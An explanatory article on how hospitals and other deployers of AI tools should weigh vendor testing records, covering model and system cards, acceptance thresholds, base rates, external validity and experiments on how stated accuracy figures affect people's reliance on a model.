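# How deployers calibrate trust in AI systems from pre-deployment testing records

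## What a testing record is, who reads it, and how trust differs from reliance

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) did not build it. A hospital buys software that flags patients at risk, or a police force licenses a face-recognition system, and must decide how far to trust it before anyone there has used it. Mostly they rely on a testing record, which is any document or figure that reports how a system performed in tests before it went into use. It may be one number in a sales brochure or a report of several hundred pages. Calibrating trust from such a record means trusting the system about as much as its performance in the organisation's own conditions deserves. This is difficult because the tests took place elsewhere, on other people's cases, and the company selling the system often ran them.

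### Kinds of testing record

The shortest kind of testing record is a single accuracy figure. A developer runs its model on held-out data, which are cases kept out of training, and reports the share of correct answers. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that decision-makers increasingly get one such figure with a model whose workings they cannot see, and that the test cases may be quite unlike the ones they will meet. A figure this short can reach everyone, from the manager who reads it in the sales pitch to the nurse who may read it on the screen, but it doesn't show them which mistakes the model makes.

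A benchmark score is a similar number, except that it comes from a standard set of tasks used to compare many models. The developer or the benchmark's maker may publish it, and its readers include researchers, journalists and anyone choosing between general-purpose models. The test set-up matters a great deal, even though the score looks more objective than a vendor's own figure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on one benchmark, a collection of unfamiliar games that the model has to work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Both figures are correct, so a buyer would need to know which set-up is closer to the product on offer.

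In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a fuller document called the model card, a one- or two-page record that a developer publishes with a model. Its nine sections include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They wanted developers to break results down by groups such as age and skin type, and to list unsuitable uses, an idea taken partly from warning labels on food and toys. Their intended readers included organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and people affected by its outputs. The actual readership is probably narrower. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, describe model cards as most relevant to people in machine learning and data science.

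A system card covers a model and the filters, interfaces and data connections that turn it into a usable product. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major models, and Microsoft publishes equivalent documents called Transparency Notes. These documents have become much longer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by someone who routinely reads system cards, puts the length of the card it covers at 319 pages. The reviewer admits to skipping parts, and a hospital's purchasing committee will presumably skip more.

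The developer writes the system card, though it may include results from outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, contains security tests that the company ran with Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. OpenAI cautions that it built its main safety tests from difficult cases, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and that it ran those tests without the safeguards included in the finished product. Even a system card can therefore report partly on something other than what the customer gets.

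For a specialised product like the hospital's, the main record is likely to be the vendor's validation study, in which the vendor runs the tool on past patients' records and compares its flags with what later happened to those patients. Vendor staff write the study, sometimes with clinicians from the hospital that supplied the data. Purchasing committees read it, as do regulators where the product needs approval. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximising trust, whereas a tester should want trust that fits the system. Readers therefore have reason to look at the study's methods before its headline figure, but the study is still worth using because the vendor may be the only party that has tested the product.

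A third-party test report comes from an organization that neither sells nor uses the system, such as a laboratory, a university team or a government institute. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report on the US Department of the Air Force, distinguishes developmental tests from operational tests. Developmental tests establish whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational tests establish whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it in the environment where they will use it. A validation study on old patient records is much closer to a developmental test, because no nurses use the system during the study.

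### Deployers, buyers and operators

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The developer or vendor is the "provider", which must give the deployer information about the system's purpose and proper use, called "instructions for use". Earlier drafts of the Act said "user" instead of "deployer" (Yesiltuna, 2026). The change helps because "user" could mean either the hospital or the nurse.

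Inside a deployer, the buyer is whoever chooses the system, such as a purchasing committee or a chief medical officer. The buyer reads the testing record, perhaps closely, makes one large decision and may never see a single output. The operator works with the outputs. A nurse on the ward sees flags throughout a shift and forms her own impression of how often they are right, but she may never have opened the validation study, and what she knows of it may come from half an hour of training. (The Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain.) Other people neither choose the system nor work with it. The European Commission's *Recital 13* acknowledges that the use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer, and in a hospital those are the patients.

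Buyers, operators, and the regulators who decide on approval need different things from a testing record, so a record that serves one of them well can be nearly useless to another. Razin and Alexander argue that operators need to understand what a system is for and when they can expect it to work, and that exactly how it works matters less to them.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, though in everyday speech a nurse who acts on an alert "trusts" it. Most of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the result is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes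 the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trustworthiness is how well the system itself can do what people count on it to do. It varies with the setting, so a tool may be trustworthy on a surgical ward and much less so in a maternity unit.

People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on the ship's automated navigation, meaning that they followed it more than its performance justified. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills under-relied on automatic controllers, rejecting them and so losing much of their potential benefit.

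Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system's capability with several terms:

- Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable it is. A nurse who thinks the hospital's tool catches nearly every deteriorating patient, when it catches half, has poorly calibrated trust.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a committee would feel about equally confident in a tool that catches half of these patients and one that catches nine in ten, its trust has low resolution.
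- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the nurse trusts the tool's warnings about breathing and doubts its warnings about kidneys, if that is where its strengths lie. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops during the weeks when the laboratory is sending results late and the tool is working from old data.

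A single accuracy figure can help with calibration but hardly at all with specificity, because it averages out the differences that specific trust would reflect.

Lee and See also sort the information that trust rests on into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A testing record is mostly information about performance, although a good model card includes some information about purpose in its section on intended use. In their reading of the research, trust that rests on only one of these tends to be volatile. A hospital that knows only its tool's percentage score may therefore lose confidence quickly after a few weeks of poor results.

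*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a less trustworthy system would have been trusted less. If a committee trusts a tool because its interface is attractive, that trust is unwarranted, even if the tool later turns out to be good.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

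Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. Yin and colleagues had people predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help, then asked how much they had trusted the model, from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). Other researchers use longer questionnaires, and there is no agreed standard. Razin and Alexander report more than 60 proposed trust measures for AI and autonomous systems, so comparing trust scores across studies is risky.

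Reliance leaves traces in what people do. In the speed-dating experiments each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then revise their own. Yin and colleagues computed two quantities from this:

- agreement fraction = cases where the final answer matches the model's ÷ all cases
- switch fraction = cases where the person first disagreed and then adopted the model's answer ÷ all cases where the person first disagreed

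Suppose someone judges 20 cases, agrees with the model from the start on 12 and keeps those answers, and switches to the model's answer on 4 of the other 8. The agreement fraction is 16/20, or 0.8, and the switch fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. The agreement fraction is high mostly because of the 12 cases in which the model changed nothing. The switch fraction isolates the model's influence but rests on fewer cases. Measuring it also requires people to commit to an answer before they see the output, which nurses on a ward would not normally do.

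Yin and colleagues present both fractions as measures of trust, but in Lee and See's terms they measure reliance, and the distinction matters. In the speed-dating experiments, the questionnaire and behavioural results were similar. However, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, found a mismatch between the trust people reported and the trust they showed in their behaviour. A survey in which hospital staff say they trust a tool is therefore weak evidence that they act on it.

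Neither fraction shows whether people were right to follow the model. A switch fraction of 1 is desirable if the model is always correct, but not if it is guessing. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. If trust hardly changes, it was based on something other than the model's quality.

### From test to outcome

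Between a vendor's test and a patient's recovery there is a chain of five links. In the hospital's case:

1. Test: the vendor runs the tool on the records of past patients.
2. Report: the vendor writes up the result.
3. Reader's belief: the committee, and later the nurses, come to a view of how good the tool is.
4. Reliance: the nurses act on its flags or ignore them.
5. Outcome: patients do better or worse than they would have done without it.

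A test misleads if the patients in the vendor's test data differ from the hospital's, which researchers call distribution shift. Even an honest vendor that trained and tested its tool at large teaching hospitals may have results that are a poor guide to how the tool will perform at a small rural one. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on test results is really trust in the evaluation. For that trust to be sound, the test data must be correctly labelled and representative, conditions must not change much after the test, and the metric must reflect what the user cares about.

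The report can introduce further problems. The vendor may state how many deteriorating patients the tool caught but leave out how many false alarms it raised, and auditors have counted omissions of this kind in such documents. Reports can also contain honest mistakes. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and on September 22 revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had run the evaluation with a wrong configuration. Copies of the card saved before the revision still contain the wrong HealthBench results.

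Readers can also draw a false belief from accurate figures. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on the games benchmark with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different test set-ups, and the outlet admits that it also published the comparison without this caveat. Similarly, members of the hospital's committee who are told that the tool is 90% accurate may wrongly conclude that nine in ten flags are genuine. Where few patients deteriorate, most flags can be false even at that accuracy.

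Even a correct belief may not lead to the right behaviour, which is to follow the tool when doing so gives the better expected result. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. In one of their examples, an operator trusts the automation but has no time to engage it. Similarly, a nurse with too many patients may believe a flag and still reach the bed an hour late. Her colleague may rely on the tool without trusting it, calling a doctor at every flag because hospital policy requires it, even though she thinks the tool is worthless.

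Finally, reliance does not determine the outcome. The nurse may respond at once, but the flag changes nothing because the doctors had already spotted the patient or intensive care has no free bed. Or she may rightly follow a tool that is usually correct, but this time it is wrong. The outcome of a single case, good or bad, is therefore poor evidence of whether anybody relied on the tool inappropriately.

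Breaks can also cancel out. If a vendor overstates its tool's accuracy and the committee habitually assumes that vendors' figures are too high, the hospital may trust the tool about as much as it deserves. But if the next vendor reports honestly, the same habit will lead the hospital to trust that vendor's tool too little.

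## What correct reliance on a test result requires

Saying that a hospital relies on its tool too much or too little assumes that there is a correct amount. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a fairly simple rule for finding that amount, at least for one output at a time, which is to weigh each possible mistake by its severity and its probability. Most of the difficulty is in finding the probability. A test score can differ greatly from this probability but is easily mistaken for it.

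### The acceptance threshold

Suppose the tool rates a patient as safe to leave until morning. The nurse can accept this output, or she can reject it and call a doctor. Wrongly accepting it costs A, because a sick patient goes unattended for hours. Wrongly rejecting it costs R, because the doctor makes a wasted trip. If the output is correct with probability p, then on average

- accepting costs (1 − p) × A
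- rejecting costs p × R

Accepting has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × A < p × R, or equivalently when p > A/(A + R). With A = 4 and R = 1, the threshold is 0.8. At p = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.4 from accepting and 0.9 from rejecting. At p = 0.7, the figures are 1.2 and 0.7, so she should call the doctor. Only the ratio of A to R matters, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a patient's life to use the rule.

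When the tool flags a patient as at risk, the consequences of the two errors are reversed. Wrongly accepting the flag wastes the doctor's trip, while wrongly rejecting it leaves a sick patient without a doctor. The threshold therefore falls to 1/5, and the nurse should act even on a flag that has only a one in four chance of being right. For a similar reason, *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) allows separate acceptance thresholds for positive and negative readings in its simulations of ways to use AI advice.

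Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in the 1970s for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This equals A/(A + R) with H in place of A and B in place of R. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

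The rule should use the deployer's costs, which may differ from the operator's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who can keep her own answer or switch to the AI's. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever her confidence in her answer is below the AI's accuracy. If she is also penalized for visibly relying on the AI, she will keep some answers she knows are probably worse than the AI's.

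### Checking the output

Often the nurse can also check. Suppose she can examine the patient herself at a loss of C = 0.5, and the examination always settles the question. Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when (1 − p) × 4 < 0.5, which means p is above 0.875. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than checking when p is below 0.5. Between these two values, she should check. If C is above 0.8, checking is never worthwhile, because 0.8 is the most she can lose on average by choosing the better of accepting and rejecting.

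Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that this two-threshold pattern is optimal for a general version of the problem, in which every answer from a language model comes with an easily obtained score, and a check that takes more effort reveals whether the answer is right. Their proof assumes that the score is calibrated, so that answers with a score of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. (This is different from calibrating a person's trust.) But they point out that a calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to check. For example, a score is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer the same probability, equal to the overall fraction of answers that are correct.

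A single accuracy figure is a score of this kind. If the nurse knows only that 85% of the tool's outputs are correct, each output's chance of being correct falls between 50% and 87.5%, so she has to check them all, at a loss of 0.5 each. Suppose instead she can tell that half the outputs are 98% likely to be correct and the other half 72%. The average is still 85%, but she can accept the first half at an expected loss of 0.08 each and check only the second, which lowers the average loss to 0.29. Kiyani and colleagues call this property sharpness.

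Real checks are fallible, and the less reliable a check is, the narrower the range of cases in which it is worth doing. Correct reliance also depends on the person's own skill. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers someone who either accepts the AI's answer or does the task herself. A correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, doing the task subtracts λ for effort, and she gets it right with probability a. She should accept the AI's answer when its probability of being correct is at least a − λ/(1 + β). With β = 4 and λ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.8 for an operator who is right 90% of the time and 0.6 for one who is right 70% of the time. Two nurses of different skill on the same ward could therefore both be right to rely on the same tool to different degrees.

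### From a test score to a probability

All these rules assume that p is known. A nurse who reads that the tool is 95% accurate might set p at 0.95 and accept all of its outputs, which would be a mistake for at least three reasons.

Correct reliance requires taking sample size into account. If the vendor's tool got 38 of 40 test cases right, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, runs from about 83.5% to 98.6%. If it got 3,800 of 4,000 right, the range is about 94% to 96%. Whether this difference matters depends on how accurate the tool must be for the deployer to rely on it. If the threshold is 80%, the small test is enough, because the whole interval lies above it. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the threshold is 90%, which falls inside the small test's interval, so 40 cases are too few to show whether the tool meets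 it.

For the small test, the usual textbook formula gives a range of 88% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using that formula for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula depends on the central limit theorem, which requires many independent cases, and test questions are often related. Likewise, 4,000 hourly readings from 40 patients may hold little more information than 40 cases would.

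An interval also concerns cases beyond those in the test. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. A buyer nearly always wants to know the latter.

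Base rates can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose the tool has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the patients who deteriorate) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of the others unflagged). The share of flags that are genuine, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common deterioration is:

| Per 1,000 patients | Ward where 30% deteriorate | Ward where 3% deteriorate |
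|---|---|---|
| Genuine flags | 270 | 27 |
| False flags | 70 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 22% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The tool is equally accurate on both wards, but the probability that a flag is correct is 0.79 on one and 0.22 on the other. Only 3% of patients on the second ward should be flagged, so a tool that never flagged anyone there would be 97% accurate.

A deployer can also calculate the tool's net benefit on each ward. With a threshold of 0.2, a false flag loses a quarter of what a genuine flag gains, so the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 270 − 70/4 = 252.5 on the first ward and 27 − 97/4 = 2.75 on the second. The proper comparison is with the better of two policies that need no tool, responding to everybody or responding to nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) calls the difference clinical utility, and calls a model harmful if the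 difference is negative at some threshold. On the first ward, responding to everybody yields 300 − 700/4 = 125, so the tool adds 127.5. On the second, the better policy is to respond to nobody, which yields 0, so the tool adds 2.75. With a threshold of 0.3, the tool would do harm on the second ward.

AUROC, a common headline figure for medical models, has the same problem. It is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ADNEX model scored 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave that score unchanged, although clinicians following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. In their view, no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

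The last reason is that an overall score is an average. Suppose the tool is right on 882 of 900 surgical patients and on 68 of 100 maternity patients. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but on the maternity ward p is 0.68, below a threshold of 0.8. A midwife who relies on the overall figure will accept outputs that she should reject or check.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that averages can mislead even when every part of the test is accurate. A bridge might have alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, with longer spans being more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate no more than 6, they should stay off, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Doubling the number of supports would shorten every span, but the walker would still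 spend 80% of the way on the longer ones. The spans stand for gaps in what a model knows, and the walker for a user whose tasks fall into large gaps more often than small ones. The argument applies only to tests that count each gap once. A test that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give the right average, though it still wouldn't show where the large gaps are.

### What licenses carrying a result from test to use

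Even a large test with full results by subgroup describes only the patients in the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) examines what entitles an institution to apply such a result to other people, an issue it calls external validity. It argues, roughly, that a result extends to a new setting only if the new cases resemble the tested ones and relate to outcomes in the same way, or if the institution can account for the differences. Neither the size of the dataset nor its demographic balance can establish this. It takes knowledge of the field, for instance of how two hospitals differ in their patients, in how common a disease is and in how staff take measurements. So whoever relies on the result has to state where it is supposed to hold and give evidence connecting the test to that setting.

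Held-out data are a weaker safeguard than they look, because if a developer splits one dataset at random into training and test cases, both sets share its quirks. Mukundan and colleagues cite research on pneumonia detection in which performance varied between hospitals and models could exploit hospital-specific information. High accuracy on familiar data also doesn't imply robustness elsewhere. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) measured five properties of more than 500 models, including accuracy on data like the training data and accuracy under distribution shift, and found them largely independent of one another.

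In the base-rate table, the two wards differ only in the share of patients who deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity are both assumed to stay at 90%. Applying the first ward's result to the second requires a justification for that assumption. If patients on the second ward deteriorate with milder signs, sensitivity there might be 70%. Then only 21 of 118 flags would be genuine, or 18%, which is below the nurse's threshold of 0.2, so the nurse should no longer act on a flag. Further testing on the first ward would not reveal the drop in sensitivity.

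The problem is worse for a chatbot that people can ask anything. Mukundan and colleagues argue that past conversations alone can't establish what users will type next, so nobody can say which population a benchmark average represents. They think a narrow, well-defined workflow is more defensible. They also argue that the provider should supply evidence of what the system can do, and the deployer should justify using it locally.

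The argument is convincing about who has to justify what, but it leaves open how much justification is enough. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and want assessors to judge each case, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether assessors would agree. The obvious remedy is for the deployer to test the system on its own cases. This replaces an assumption with a measurement, though often one based on a small sample. A hospital that can label only 40 cases gets the wide interval described above, so it may have to combine its own imprecise result with a more precise one from elsewhere.

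### Measuring how far people fall short

Given the rule, we can ask how much people lose by departing from it. Many researchers define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. By that definition, a nurse who sensibly follows a tool that is correct 95% of the time over-relies on it in the other 5% of cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on what a person could have known at the time.

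Their reliance level is essentially the switch fraction that Yin and colleagues used, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Suppose a nurse and the tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 60 of them, about breathing, the tool is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, about kidneys, it is right 30% of the time. The framework compares several policies:

| Policy | Guo and colleagues' term | Expected correct answers |
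|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool (never following it gives 40) | Rational baseline | 60 |
| Follow it on breathing only | Rational benchmark | 76 |
| Follow it 80 times, in the best-chosen cases | Mis-reliant rational benchmark | 68 |
| Follow it 80 times, in cases chosen at random | Behavioural performance | 56 |

The most that the nurse can gain by combining her judgement with the tool's is 76 − 60 = 16 answers, and the framework expresses each loss as a share of those 16. If she behaves as in the last row, she loses 76 − 68 = 8 answers by following the tool too often, a reliance loss of 8/16, or 0.5. She loses another 68 − 56 = 12 by following it in the wrong cases, a discrimination loss of 12/16, or 0.75. Together, these losses leave her worse off than if she had always followed the tool.

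A second nurse follows the tool 60 times, the ideal number, but she also chooses when to follow it at random. Her reliance loss is zero, and she gets only 52 answers right. An accurate overall figure might correct the first nurse's reliance level, since reliance loss can come from a wrong belief about how good the tool is in general. It would not help the second nurse, who needs to know that the tool is good on breathing and bad on kidneys.

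Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led participants to over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. In the third, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from combining their judgments with the AI's.

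Like the switch fraction, the measure requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, and it covers only choices between two answers. Its main estimate of the benchmark also assumes that a perfect decision-maker could have foreseen the observed outcomes, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

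Judging people by this standard is fair only if they had the information to meet it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best choice. A common fault was stating the model's held-out accuracy and then showing participants cases on which its accuracy was different. Claims of over-reliance therefore call for caution, including claims about deployers. A committee that never learned the base rate in the vendor's test has not misjudged the evidence in the way a committee with the full figures might.

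### Can deployers estimate any of this?

One could object that no real hospital knows A, R or p. Medicine has had the threshold rule for about half a century, but Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that doctors have not used it widely, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those doctors act on. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on how to determine a treatment threshold, despite repeated attempts. Good probabilities may not help either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes research in which many radiologists who knew that an AI's probabilities were well calibrated still overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

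The radiologists show that people can fail to follow the rule, but that doesn't make the rule wrong. Hullman and colleagues say the same of their own standard, which they offer as a yardstick, not a description of how people think. A rough idea of how harmful each kind of error is will often be enough. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in several countries chose thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%. A hospital equally unsure of the threshold for its own tool should still act on flags that are right 79% of the time, because 79% is above the whole range. It would have to think harder about the harms only for flags that are right 22% of the time, which is within the range. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes an attempt to derive such thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms.

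A deployer can sometimes do without p as well. Kiyani and colleagues give a procedure that starts with provisional thresholds, checks a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise accept or reject, and adjusts the thresholds as it finds errors. It keeps both kinds of error close to targets the user sets, whatever the quality of the score. It needs a check that reveals whether an output was correct, which may take days on a ward.

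The objection is strongest against anyone who expects a nurse to do this arithmetic at the bedside. But the rule also shows what a buyer needs to find in the testing record, and that use of it doesn't depend on precise estimates. The deployer has to supply the costs and its own base rate. The record has to supply the rest:

- the number of test cases, and how many separate patients they came from
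- sensitivity and specificity as separate figures, with the share of true cases in the test
- results for each patient group and each task
- where, when and how the vendor collected the data
- whether the tool's probabilities match what happened, if it gives any
- how well clinicians did on the same cases without the tool

A deployer can't make up for facts missing from a testing record by reading it more carefully. For example, on a ward where 3% of patients deteriorate, a deployer who knows only that a tool is 90% accurate can't tell whether it catches all of those patients and wrongly flags about a tenth of the others, or catches none of them.

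## Experiments that tell people an accuracy figure

In several experiments, researchers tested whether people use an accuracy figure sensibly by showing them different figures for the same tool and comparing how often they followed it. If the figures are assigned at random, any difference should come from the figure. Nearly all of these experiments were done with members of the public. They found that a figure can change how much people rely on a tool, but not by much, and by less once people learn how the tool did on their own cases.

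### The speed-dating experiments

The best-known of these experiments are three on speed dating by Yin and colleagues. In the first, 1,994 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read one participant's details and ratings of the other person, then guessed whether that participant wanted to meet again. They guessed once before seeing a model's answer and once after.

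Yin and colleagues told four groups of participants that the model's accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, with a different figure for each group, and gave a fifth group no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. The experiment used 40 dates for which all four models made the same predictions, 80% of them correct. After 20 dates, all participants saw their own score so far and the model's score, which was always 80%.

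Before this feedback, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high. The table gives the size of the effect as eta squared, the share of the variation between people that a factor accounts for:

| Effect of stated accuracy (eta squared) | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

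The stated accuracy figure accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in how readily people switched to the model's answer. After feedback, the effect was still detectable but less than a quarter of its earlier size.

People also failed to distinguish between most of the figures. Before feedback, those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure behaved much alike, and so did those who saw 90% or 95%. After feedback, even the difference between those who saw 70% and those who saw 90% was no longer detectable.

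People can reasonably follow a model much more often when its stated accuracy is 90% than when it is 70%. Both kinds of error are equally bad here, so people should go with whichever guess is more likely to be right. Someone who expects to be right 75% of the time should ignore a model that is right 70% of the time and follow one that is right 90% of the time. But she should then follow it nearly always, unless she can tell which of its predictions are bad. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) summarises agreement with the model in this experiment as about 75% with no stated figure and only 80% at the two highest figures, which means that people told the model was 95% accurate still rejected about one prediction in five.

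Paying participants for correct predictions made no detectable difference. Half received a flat $1.50, while the others could earn up to $4 more, at 10 cents per correct prediction.

A second experiment, with 757 people, tested what happens when the model does much worse or much better than 80%. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its observed accuracy was 55% or 100%. After feedback, the stated figure still influenced people who had seen the model score 100%, but it had no detectable influence on those who had seen it score 55%. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, suggests that seeing a model perform badly does not erase the stated figure's influence. It used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and the figure still affected people who had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too narrow for the second experiment to detect an effect.

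The third experiment also showed that people react strongly to feedback. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, depending on the group. In the second half, every group saw the same predictions, 80% of them correct. People followed these predictions less when the model's first-half score had been worse, whatever its stated accuracy.

### Twenty cases against five hundred

If the 40 dates were typical of the test cases, people gave the stated figure too little weight after feedback. The 95% model had got about 475 of its 500 held-out cases right. Adding the 16 correct predictions out of 20 makes 491 out of 520, or 94%. For the 60% model, the same sum gives 316 out of 520, or 61%. Seeing those 20 cases should hardly have changed people's trust, and the groups should have stayed nearly as far apart as before.

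If the dates differed from the test cases, however, the model's score on the dates was the better guide. They did differ, because Yin and colleagues had selected dates on which every model would score 80%, though the participants knew only that the test set was large. Yin and colleagues therefore see some sense in people relying on their own cases when conditions may have changed, but warn that people may abandon an accurate model after a few unlucky predictions. A hospital is in much the same position if its new tool does worse in the first month than in the vendor's study.

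The feedback in these experiments also gave only the percentage of the first 20 predictions that were right, not whether any particular prediction was. This is more like a second test report than ordinary experience, so the experiments in effect compare a vendor's figure with the result of a small local evaluation. A nurse gets such a summary only if someone at the hospital compiles it.

The feedback screen also showed people their own accuracy, which seems to have mattered a lot. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after feedback in every group, even among people who had just learned that a model with a stated accuracy of 95% had scored only 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had scored at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues conclude from an exploratory analysis that people probably compared the model's score with their own and followed the model more if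 it had done better. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that scored 55%. Even people who had scored below 55% did not follow that model significantly more afterwards.

How much an operator should rely on a tool depends on the operator's own skill as well as the tool's, so it makes sense to compare the two. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make predictions on their own before they use a model, so that they learn how good they are. A testing record can't supply that information unless the vendor also tested people like the operator on the same cases.

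The experiment also complicates the idea that an accuracy figure works well if people follow the model in proportion to it. Nearly all participants were less accurate than the model, so most would have scored higher by following it more. The 90% and 95% figures overstated the model's accuracy on these dates, but they pushed people towards better predictions. The 60% figure was too low, and people who saw it followed the model less.

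### Adding confidence scores

A separate figure for each prediction might show people which predictions to doubt, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction, the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Some groups saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and others only scores between 80% and 100%. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and it was right about 55% or 95% of the first 20 dates.

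Among people whose model was 55% accurate in the first half, higher confidence scores raised the average estimate of a prediction's chance of being correct by 7.2 percentage points but did not reliably change how often people followed the predictions. In the same groups, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the switch fraction, a measure of how often people changed their answer to match the model's, by 5.5 points.

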